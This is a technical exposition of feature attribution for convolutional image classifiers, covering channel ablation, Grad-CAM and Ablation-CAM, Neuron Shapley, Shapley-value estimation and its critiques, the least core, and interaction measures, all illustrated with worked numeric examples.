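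Channels don't correspond one to one with visible parts. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled each channel by comparing the positions where it responded most strongly (its top 1%) with regions that a second model had labelled as trees, heads, snow and so on, and choosing the best match. The 512 channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some labels, such as "airplane" and "head", belonged to several channels, and a single channel could respond to the heads of all the people in a picture. The labels are approximate. For one "airplane" channel, the positions of strongest response and the airplanes overlapped in only 9% of the area they covered together.

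In the earlier example of two dogs, suppose that one channel supplies the signals for both heads. Removing it lowers the logit from 6 to 0, far more than covering either head alone does. Conversely, covering one head in a real photograph would probably weaken the channels for heads, ears, eyes and fur together. In general, one can't work out the drop from covering a part by measuring the drop from removing a channel, or vice versa.

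### Overwriting the channel

The procedure for one image is:

1. Run the network, record the logit for the class of interest and save the output of the chosen layer.
2. Overwrite one channel at every position, with zero, with its mean over many images, or with its values from another image.
3. Run only the layers that come after it.
4. Subtract the new logit from the original one.
5. If the values came from another image, repeat with several images and average the drops.

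Because of step 3, each run takes less computation than a full one, but every channel still needs its own run. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), a paper on heat maps, puts the total at hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

The choice of replacement matters here too. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) fix a channel at its mean, so it carries no information about the image but later layers still receive its average signal. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the mean with zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. As they removed more channels, using the mean did significantly more damage than using zero.

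One possible reason is that many channels are 0 on most images. Suppose a channel is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth, so its mean is 1. On the nine images, replacing its values with zero changes nothing, while replacing them with the mean adds a faint signal that never occurred in training. Zero is less obviously the right replacement before a ReLU, where values can be negative and zero doesn't mean that the pattern is absent.

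Copying the channel from other images applies the marginal sampling of prediction difference analysis to a channel instead of a patch. Each copied grid is realistic on its own but may be inconsistent with the other channels, for example by indicating a car's wheel where they indicate fur. Zeroing a channel can also produce a combination that never occurs in training. Removing channels avoids false edges in the image, but later layers may still receive out-of-distribution inputs.

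### Batch normalisation, residual connections and later ReLUs

In many networks, a convolution passes its output to batch normalisation and then to a ReLU. A channel set to zero after the ReLU stays at zero, but one set to zero before the normalisation comes out as a constant, such as the 0.5 in the earlier example, and so still sends a signal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, remove a channel by setting its filter's weights and bias to zero, which would leave that constant behind if batch normalisation follows. Morcos and colleagues overwrite the channel's activity instead.

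The later layers should also keep using the averages stored during training. If the software recalculates them from the altered data, the normalisation may partly cancel the effect of the removal.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add a block's input x to the output F(x) of its convolutions. If a channel has the value 3 in x and 1 in F(x) at one position, the sum there is 4. Zeroing the channel in F(x) removes only this block's contribution and leaves 3. Zeroing it in the sum also removes what earlier blocks contributed, but later blocks can add to the same channel again. Reports of removing a channel from a ResNet therefore need to specify whether it was zeroed in F(x) or in the sum.

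Later ReLUs can make the drop in score smaller, larger or negative. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(a − b) from channels a and b, which both have the value 1. Its output is 0. Removing b raises the output to 1, because b was cancelling a. Removing a leaves the output at 0, because ReLU(−1) is also 0.

### Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM

If the chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling and a weighted sum, no later ReLU can interfere. Write A^k for channel k, Z for its number of positions and w_k for its weight in the class's logit. Removing channel k then lowers the logit y by exactly

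w_k × the average of A^k over its positions.

Grad-CAM extends this idea to networks with more layers in between. It gives each channel a weight equal to its average slope:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A^k_ij, summed over all positions (i, j).

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel k by its weight α_k, adds the results at each position and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a coarse heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a "partial linearization" of the later layers.

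The weight α_k is a sensitivity and not a drop. By the first-order formula for gradient times input, zeroing a channel lowers the score by about Σ (∂y/∂A^k_ij)·A^k_ij. If every slope in the channel is equal to the average, this becomes

estimated drop = α_k × the sum of A^k over its positions.

With global average pooling, every slope is w_k/Z, so the estimate equals the exact drop.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replace the slope with a measured drop. If S is the original score and S_k is the score with channel k set to zero, the formula, which *Cluster-CAM* restates, is

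weight = (S − S_k)/S.

The two kinds of weight differ even in the simple case. Suppose that there are two channels and no constant term, so the score is 6:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight w | 4 | 1 |
| Average activity | 0.5 | 4 |
| Measured drop | 2 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM weight × Z | 4 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM weight | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Grad-CAM gives channel 1 the larger weight, while Ablation-CAM gives it to channel 2, whose removal causes the larger drop. Both methods then multiply each channel's weight by its activity to make the map. In Grad-CAM's map, the channels' totals are in the ratio 2:4, the same as their drops. In Ablation-CAM's map, the ratio is 1:16 because the weights already depend on activity, which is therefore counted twice. For a network of this kind, Grad-CAM's map explains the score better, even though Ablation-CAM's weights reflect the drops better than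 Grad-CAM's weights do.

When there are more layers between the channel and the score, the measured weight can reflect an effect that the slope does not. Suppose the later layers compute 5·min(1, a) and the channel's value a is 3. A small change in a does not change the score, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0 and it disappears from the map. Removing the channel lowers the score from 5 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 1.

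Dividing by S is harmless when S is positive, because it scales all the weights on an image equally. If S is a negative logit, the division reverses every sign, so a channel that supports the class gets a negative weight. The undivided drop keeps the correct sign in both cases.

Both methods also reduce a channel to one number, which loses information about where the network uses it. Suppose a channel responds equally in the top and bottom halves of a picture, but the later layers use only the top half. The slopes are 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM highlights both halves. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau show, in theory and with a specially constrained VGG-like network, that most methods in this family can mark parts of an image as important when the network cannot use them.

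These maps are often ranked by "average drop", which measures how much confidence the network loses when the image is masked with the map, so lower is better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) reports that on VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 66.42 and Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative method, scored 0.15. A low average drop is therefore weak evidence that a method has weighted the channels correctly.

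### One channel at a time

The best-known studies of channel removal, from 2018 to 2020, measured accuracy over many images rather than the score on a single image. They used networks such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, so their percentages may not apply to newer networks.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks that merely memorise their training data depend more on individual channels. They shuffled some of the training labels to force networks to memorise, then zeroed growing numbers of channels in random order. The channels were in the last three layers of an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster.

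The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Networks trained with batch normalisation were also more robust. A small drop from removing a channel may therefore reflect how the network was trained as much as what the channel detects.

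Morcos and colleagues' most disputed finding concerned selectivity, which is high when a channel responds mainly to one class. In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing highly selective channels tended to do less damage than removing the others, with a rank correlation of −0.428. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective channels might be misleading.

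Zhou and colleagues replied that averaging over all classes can hide large drops in individual ones. When they removed a channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and 15% for "bedroom". Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50%. With 365 classes of equal size, a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so both sets of results can be right.

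Zhou and colleagues usually report the worst-hit class for each channel, but the largest of 365 noisy differences would be above zero even if the channel did nothing. They partly address this by also removing random combinations of channels. Removing single channels caused larger losses in the worst-hit classes than removing random combinations did, which suggests that the specialisation is real.

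### Why a group can matter when its members don't

Bau and colleagues removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels by how much accuracy fell on the training images when they zeroed each one, then tested groups on other images without retraining. They measured how well the network told the class from all the others, with 50% as chance. The results for "ski resort" were:

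| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing each class's top 20 channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

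Such results arise partly because the channels' contributions add up. If 20 channels each add 0.3 to a logit and don't interact, removing one lowers the logit by 0.3 and removing all of them lowers it by 6. This can look like a sudden collapse when measured by accuracy. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by 1 point, removing three of the channels leaves the prediction unchanged, and removing a fourth reverses it.

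Redundancy, as between the two dogs' heads, can make the difference larger still. Suppose that three channels all detect dogs' heads, each has the value 1, and the later layers compute

3·min(2, a₁ + a₂ + a₃).

With all three channels present, the score is 6. Removing any one channel leaves it at 6, removing two lowers it to 3, and removing all three lowers it to 0. To tell whether channels are redundant or their effects simply add up, we have to compare the drop in logit from removing the whole group with the sum of the drops from removing each channel separately. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two cases.

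Dropout switches off random channels during training, and Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can withstand this by copying information into just enough other channels. Zhou and colleagues found that applying dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing any one of that layer's channels, but increased the damage from removing channels in the layer before it.

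Ghorbani and Zou's method, Neuron Shapley, looks for important channels that single removals miss. It gives each channel its Shapley value, which here averages over the orders of removal. In the example above, each head channel gets 2 instead of 0. Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels before its final layer, far too many to try every order, so the program estimates the values:

1. Put the channels in a random order and remove them one after another, fixing each at its mean.
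2. Record the change in accuracy after each removal. Once accuracy falls below a set threshold, treat the remaining changes as zero.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each channel's changes.
4. Stop sampling a channel once it is clear whether it belongs among the top 100.

Removing the 10 channels with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels did not change the accuracy. In tests on four classes, including "zebra" and "dumbbell", Neuron Shapley found critical channels more effectively than ranking channels by the drop from removing each one alone. It also did better than conductance, which extends integrated gradients to channels. Removing the top 20 channels for "carousel" lowered that class's accuracy to 8% when the channels were ranked by Neuron Shapley and to 40% when they were ranked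 by conductance.

Accuracy fell to 8% in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment but barely changed when Bau and colleagues removed 20 channels. Bau and colleagues chose channels for one class from one late layer, while Ghorbani and Zou chose channels for all classes from the whole network. Many of Ghorbani and Zou's channels were in early layers that detect colours and simple textures, so removing them affected every later layer. Some of the loss may also come from the later layers receiving out-of-distribution inputs.

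Some channels have negative values, which means they make the network worse on average. In a smaller network that classified faces by gender, zeroing such channels raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing a group of channels can therefore raise performance substantially as well as lower it.

### From channels to object parts

A list of score drops for numbered channels is hard to interpret. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) instead give the contribution of each object part, such as a bird's head or tail. They add a convolutional layer to the network and a training penalty that pushes each channel in the top layers to respond to one part in one place. After training the network to recognise a single category, they assign each channel to a part.

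A channel's contribution is gradient times input, with the channel's activity as the input. Since the layers that follow contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, the logit for a given image is exactly

y = Σ g·x + b,

where x is the activity at each position in each channel, g is the slope and b is whatever remains. To simplify the calculation, Zhang and colleagues then summarise each channel by one activity and one slope, which makes the equation approximate. Even the exact version predicts a removal correctly only if no later ReLU switches, as with any use of gradient times input.

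The decision tree groups images in which the network uses its channels in similar ways. At first, each image of the category has its own node and list of slopes. The program then repeatedly merges pairs of nodes, choosing pairs it can merge without losing too much ability to tell the category from other images. Each merged node keeps a shared list of slopes and drops the less important channels. One node might describe standing birds, which the network recognises by their heads, and another flying birds, which it recognises by their wings. A part's contribution is the sum of its channels' contributions.

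Zhang and colleagues checked these estimates against real removals. For each part, they deleted the activity of all its channels and measured the drop in the logit. On photographs of birds, the average error was 1.3% of the average score with the coarsest groups and 0.9% with much finer groups. The largest error was 2.8%, for the breast. These errors are small compared with the whole score, but a part may contribute only a few per cent of that score. The formula also averages signed differences, so overestimates on some images can cancel underestimates on others.

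A second test compared each channel's contribution in the tree with its contribution on the individual image. For VGG-16, the agreement was only 0.21 to 0.23 with the coarsest groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 1.00 when every image had its own node, but this was guaranteed because the test calculated the "true" contributions as the same products of slope and activity, instead of measuring the drops in score.

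The charts of part contributions use absolute values, so they don't show whether a part raised or lowered the score. As with retraining on masked images, the contributions describe the modified network. Zhang and colleagues add that the penalty is incompatible with the skip connections in residual networks, so it can't be used with ResNet-50.

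## Sharing the score among features that depend on one another

In the two-dog example, removing only the first dog's head (A) lowers the logit by 2, removing only the second dog's head (B) doesn't change it, and removing only the first dog's body (C) lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 4, which leaves 2 of the logit's 6 points unaccounted for. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, is the most common way to divide all 6 points among the features.

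The same thing happens with real photographs. Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks*, located objects by covering rectangles with the mean colour of the training images and looking for the largest drops in a convolutional network's score. This failed on a photograph of two dogs, where covering one lowered the score only a little because the network still responded to the other. When a picture had several similar objects, the method often drew one box around all of them, since covering them together caused the largest drop.

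Other parts of the scene can substitute for a covered object, just as a second copy of it can. In the same study, covering a bald eagle barely lowered the score, probably because the network had learned to associate the landscape with eagles. Covering a basketball had little effect when the player was still in view.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group whose members work together. Applied to an image, it starts with every feature removed and adds them back one at a time. Each feature gets the change in score that occurs when it is added, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Three features have six orders:

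| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. As a formula, with n features and S standing for any set that leaves out feature i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

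The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley showed that only one rule has four particular properties, which Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score with all features present. (This assumes a score of 0 with none present. Otherwise they add up to the difference between the two scores.)
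- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the score by the same amount get equal values.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two parts, a feature's value is the sum of its values for each part.

We can use these properties to find the answer for the two dogs without listing any orders. The logit is the sum of 4·max(A, B) and 2·ReLU(A + C − 1). A and B are interchangeable in the first term, so they get 2 points each. A and C are interchangeable in the second, so they get 1 point each. The totals are again 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

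Covering a single feature measures only one of the changes in this average, the one that occurs when the feature is added last. That change has a weight of 1/n for n features, or 0.5% in an image with 200 regions. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), a paper on language models, proves that score drops from single removals can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

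A feature's Shapley value can be larger or smaller than the drop in score when the feature is removed. B has a Shapley value of 2, but removing it doesn't change the score, while C has a value of 1 and removing it lowers the score by 2. We also can't work out the drops from the Shapley values. A network with the logit 3A + 2B + C would have the same three Shapley values, but its drops would be 3, 2 and 1 instead of 2, 0 and 2.

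### Estimating the values for a whole image

With 200 regions there are about 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, so programs estimate the Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. The simplest method removes the regions one at a time, in many random orders, and averages the score changes for each region. Neuron Shapley uses random orders in this way for channels. Each order takes about one run of the network per region and gives one score change for every region.

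The number of orders needed depends on how much a region's contribution varies from order to order. Suppose 200 regions share a logit of 10, so the average value is 0.05, and a typical region's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, as large as the average value. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders, or 2 million runs. At about 400 runs per second, the speed of the VGG-16 occlusion maps described earlier, that would take nearly an hour and a half for one photograph.

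KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP software, uses regression instead. It looks for one number per feature such that adding up the numbers for the visible features predicts the score as closely as possible. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, give the weight of each set of s visible features out of n as proportional to

1 / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. If the fit includes every set and the numbers must add up to the full score, the result is exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a sample of sets. The weights favour sets with very few or nearly all features: with 200 regions, the sets with one visible region together get about 50 times the weight of those with 100.

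For the two dogs, all six sets of one or two parts have the same weight, and the best formula is 3A + 2B + C. Its prediction for each set is off by 1 or 2 points. For example, with the second dog's head removed, the formula predicts a logit of 4, but the network gives 6. Shapley values are the best additive summary by this standard, but they still describe the network poorly if the features interact strongly.

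Czarnecki and colleagues divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and used 50,000 samples. They report that 1,000 samples took roughly an hour on a supercomputer with Nvidia A100 processors, so all 50,000 would have taken about 50 hours at that rate. But that time included estimating how much of its value each region shared with every other region. Their procedure needs about 30,000 runs per order for this, compared with about 247 for Shapley values alone, so calculating only the Shapley values should be far quicker.

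### The weight of heavily masked images

The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of features already present. With 200 regions, half of the weight therefore goes to images with more than half of the regions covered, and only a tenth goes to images with at least 90% of the regions visible.

Heavily masked images are also the ones on which a convolutional network is least reliable, as ResNet-50's drift towards "crossword puzzle" showed. The mask's effect partly cancels because each step compares two images with nearly the same mask. It doesn't cancel completely, because efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the full image's score minus the fully masked image's score. Suppose the full image has a "dog" logit of 6 and an image without evidence for any class ought to have a logit of 0. If an entirely grey image gets −3 because its appearance disturbs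 the network, the Shapley values must add up to 9 instead of 6. The formula then credits parts of the photograph with 3 extra points that come from the grey.

A single removal covers only one region, so its result contains much less of this error, but it can't show that the second dog's head is redundant. Someone estimating Shapley values can check for the problem without running the network any more times by saving each change in score along with the number of regions visible at the time. If a region's contribution is about the same whether 20 or 180 of 200 regions are visible, the average is a fair summary. If the contribution changes sign, the average doesn't show that the region raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others.

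### One image, several sets of Shapley values

The choice of replacement affects Shapley values as it does single drops. Take the earlier network with the score 2·x₁, on an image whose two pixels always match and are both 1:

| Replacement | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal sampling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last row, the ignored pixel x₂ gets half of the credit because its value reveals x₁. Janzing and colleagues object to this result.

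Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that such differences make the claim of uniqueness meaningless. The four properties determine how to divide a given set of scores, but not how to score an image with missing features. The paper also objects to crediting features that the model never uses. It proposes Baseline Shapley, which compares the input with one fixed reference, like the first row of the table. This suits measuring a score drop, but in photographs a fixed reference again leaves grey squares where features were removed.

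Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither marginal nor conditional sampling handles dependent features satisfactorily. Marginal sampling tests the model on combinations of feature values unlike its training data, while conditional sampling needs a model of how every set of features relates to the rest. They acknowledge that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be useful, for instance to show that the model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive attribute.

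They also show that, with conditional sampling, adding an exact copy of one feature changes the values of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. A similar problem arises when an image is divided more finely, whatever replaces the removed parts. Suppose a network gives 6 points if a dog's head and body are both visible and 0 otherwise. The head and body get 3 points each. If the body is then split into front and back halves, and either half is enough along with the head, the head's value rises to 4 and each half gets 1. If both halves must be visible, all three pieces get 2. Removing the head lowers the score by 6 in every case.

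### Does a fair division answer the question?

Kumar and colleagues also question the four properties. Additivity is the hardest to justify, since game theorists have described it as "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules would satisfy the remaining three properties, such as an equal split among all features that ever affect the score. For the two dogs, that rule gives every part 2 points. An equal split would describe a linear model badly, but the Shapley value can be just as crude for a non-linear one. If the score is the product of several independent features, each with an average of zero, the Shapley value (with absent features averaged out) gives them equal shares however large or small each one is.

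A positive value also doesn't mean that increasing a feature would raise the score. Their example is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the score is 2 and the average score is 0, so x gets a value of 2. But the score is highest at x = 1, so changing x in either direction lowers it. They point out that the effect of a particular change is only one of the terms averaged to get the value.

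Two later papers compare Shapley values with a stricter definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get a higher value than a relevant one.

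These results show why it is a mistake to read a Shapley value of zero as "unimportant". If an image has two features, and adding one of them lowers the score by 2 when the other is absent but raises it by 2 when the other is present, that feature's Shapley value is 0. Removing it from the full image still lowers the score by 2. The results don't show that the Shapley value is calculated incorrectly, because an average change in score is different from a rule that guarantees a label.

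### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what someone can conclude from an attribution alone about how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions are complete (the same property as efficiency) and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would have by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

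The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The question concerns changes to a feature within some range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that the method compares the image with.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the range and continue outside it as simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet this condition.

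Under these assumptions, every attribution value is compatible with every behaviour inside the range. Suppose someone uses the value to decide between two behaviours, such as whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. The worst-case probability of being right when it rises and the worst-case probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

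A one-pixel example shows why. The pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. In one network, the score equals the pixel's value. In another, the score rises from 0 to 1.1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 1 as the pixel reaches 1. Completeness means the pixel's attribution is 1 in both networks. Yet slightly darkening the pixel lowers the first network's score and raises the second's. The proof similarly changes the function outside the range until the attribution reaches any desired number.

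But replacing this pixel with 0 lowers both scores by exactly 1, as the attribution predicts. The theorem is about changes that stay away from the baseline, whereas removing a feature often means changing it to the baseline, so the theorem doesn't prove that Shapley values are useless for predicting a score drop. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it does apply when someone uses Shapley values calculated with a black baseline to predict the effect of inpainting a patch with colours close to the original. When the replacement is the baseline itself, Shapley values can still fail to predict the drop because features interact, as with the two networks that had the same Shapley values and different drops.

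SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but the inference from the attribution to the model's behaviour fails. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem is therefore misleading, because it says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A worst-case result may not reflect typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. On the image data, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. Each feature there was a single pixel,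 and we can learn little about the effect of covering a dog's head by slightly changing one pixel.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model directly. Measuring a single score drop this way takes two runs of the network, far fewer than any Shapley estimate needs.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Enouen and Liu accept the negative results but try to determine exactly when they apply. For Shapley values with conditional sampling, they prove that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if those models contain no feature interactions, including redundancy from correlated inputs. They suggest testing for this by training an additive model, which is a sum of one function per feature, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, SHAP is generally trustworthy.

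Additive models often pass this test on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap when the task was classifying birds from photographs. The gap might mean only that additive models are hard to train on images, though Enouen and Liu also take it as a reason for caution about SHAP. Their defense of Shapley values therefore applies mostly to tabular data, where convolutional networks aren't needed.

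*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, showing that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It argues that this is more surprising than failure on complicated functions. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. For the two dogs, this would mean treating both heads as one feature, though one still has to find the right groups.

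### Faster estimates

Other methods compute Shapley values faster without changing their definition. FastSHAP uses the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP to train a second model on many images, which then outputs the Shapley values of a new image directly. Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP trains an additive model whose terms are the Shapley values, so one forward pass is enough. Both save a lot of time when there are many images to explain. However, the second model adds its own errors, and computing the values faster doesn't remove the drawbacks of averaging.

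Czarnecki and colleagues use Shapley values to pick a few key regions. In the bear photograph, seven of the ten regions with the highest values were on the bear's shoulders. Their method lowers the values of related regions each time it picks one, and this spread the choices out. Compared with the ten highest-valued regions, the chosen regions had a total Shapley value 27% lower, but their shared effects were 67% lower.

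### Contributions that change sign

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study features that raise the score in a mostly hidden image but lower it in a nearly complete one. They trained ResNet-50 to tell dogs, cats and birds apart, with a red marker on every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures, and kept 100 cat pictures in which the marker's effect reversed. Adding the marker raised the cat logit by an average of 0.351 when the visible patches gave little evidence for "cat", and lowered it by 0.373 when they gave strong evidence. Despite this reversal, the marker's patches had a positive average Shapley value of 0.220 each.

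One remedy is to change the weights. The weighted Banzhaf value makes each of the other features visible with probability p and averages the resulting changes in score. For the two dogs, p = 0.9 gives A 2.2, B 0.4 and C 1.8. These values are close to the drops from removing each feature alone, which are 2, 0 and 2, and they equal those drops at p = 1. In the marker experiment, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the marker's credit by about 0.6.

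A high p also avoids heavily masked images, but it gives up efficiency, since the three values for the dogs add up to 4.4 instead of 6. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that concentrating on nearly complete images can hide a feature's usefulness in sparse ones, as it does with the spare head.

They prefer the least core, another way to divide the score that comes from game theory. Instead of averaging, it requires that every set of features receive at least the score it achieves alone, or as near to that as possible. If xᵢ is feature i's share, the conditions are:

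- all the shares add up to the full score
- for every set S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S) − ε

with ε as small as possible. For the two dogs, the smallest possible ε is 2. B must then get 2, while A can get anything from 2 to 4 and C gets the rest of the remaining 4 points. The Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1 are one of the solutions, so the least core doesn't always disagree with them. It also often needs an additional rule to choose among its solutions.

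The least core has a direct link to the score drop. The condition for the set of all features except i implies that

xᵢ ≤ (score drop of i) + ε.

A feature whose removal raises the score therefore can't get much credit unless ε is large. The Shapley value has no such limit.

In the marker experiment, the least core gave the marker 0.041 per patch, while the Shapley value gave it 0.220. Nagarajan and colleagues also examined 354 regions of ordinary photographs, chosen because their effect on ResNet-50 reversed in the same way. On average, the Shapley values for a region added up to 2.34 and the least-core shares to 1.26. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to an image that already showed most of the evidence lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley values still gave the fire 3.60, and the least core gave it 0.85. For comparison regions without a reversal, the least core gave slightly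 more credit than the Shapley values did.

These results support the claim that the least core gives less credit to such regions, but the regions were selected for the pattern that the theory describes. Their average share of 1.26 is still large for regions that lower the score when the rest of the object is visible.

Their method of estimating the least core may be partly responsible. The full calculation has one condition for every set of features, so they sampled 6,400 sets for the marker experiment, making each of the 64 patches visible with a probability of one half. Nearly all of these sets hide around half of the image. A region's share is linked to its score drop by the set in which everything except that region is visible, and this set has almost no chance of being in the sample. Nagarajan and colleagues mention related work in which sampling made harmful features harder to identify.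 Adding that one set for each region of interest would require one extra run of the network each time and would restore the link to the measured drop.

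## Measuring interactions between features

Four runs of the network are enough to measure the interaction between two features in one image, even though the network processes them non-linearly. The result holds only for the score, replacement and set of other visible features used, and changing any of these can change its size or even its sign. Measuring every interaction in a photograph is impractical because there are far too many combinations to test.

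### Four scores for one pair

Let S be the other features that are visible, called the context. The interaction between features i and j is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

The interaction between features i and j is what i adds to the score when j is visible, minus what i adds when j is hidden. A result of zero means neither feature affects what the other contributes. A positive result means synergy, and a negative one usually means redundancy.

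If the context is the rest of the full image, the formula becomes

drop for i + drop for j − drop for both.

For the two dogs' heads, A and B, the interaction is 2 + 0 − 6 = −4. For head A and body C it is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and for B and C it is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0.

Some negative interactions do not come from redundancy. Suppose a score is 1 if exactly one of two features is visible and 0 otherwise. On an image with both, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 because each feature cancels the other's effect. It is worth reporting the four scores along with the interaction so that readers can tell cancellation from redundancy.

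### Harsanyi dividends for larger groups

For groups of any size, game theory offers the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a group's score that its smaller subgroups don't account for:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every set T inside S, including the empty set and S itself.

For two features, the dividend is their pairwise interaction with everything else hidden. In the two-dog example, the dividends are 4 for A, 4 for B, −4 for A and B together, and 2 for A and C together. All the others are 0, including the one for all three parts.

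The score of a visible set is the sum of the dividends of every group inside it. For example, with A and C visible, the logit is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The dividends contain the same information as the full table of scores.

The score drop and the Shapley value summarise this list in different ways. The drop for A is the sum of every dividend that involves A, which is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The Shapley value, as Enouen and Liu also write it, divides each dividend equally among the group's members, so A's value is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3.

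### The choice of score

The earlier network with the logit 3a + 3b − 1 has no interaction on the logit scale, since 5 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 0. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.993 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.269 = −0.50. Both values are correct, but only the logit value describes how the network combines the two features before the final sigmoid.

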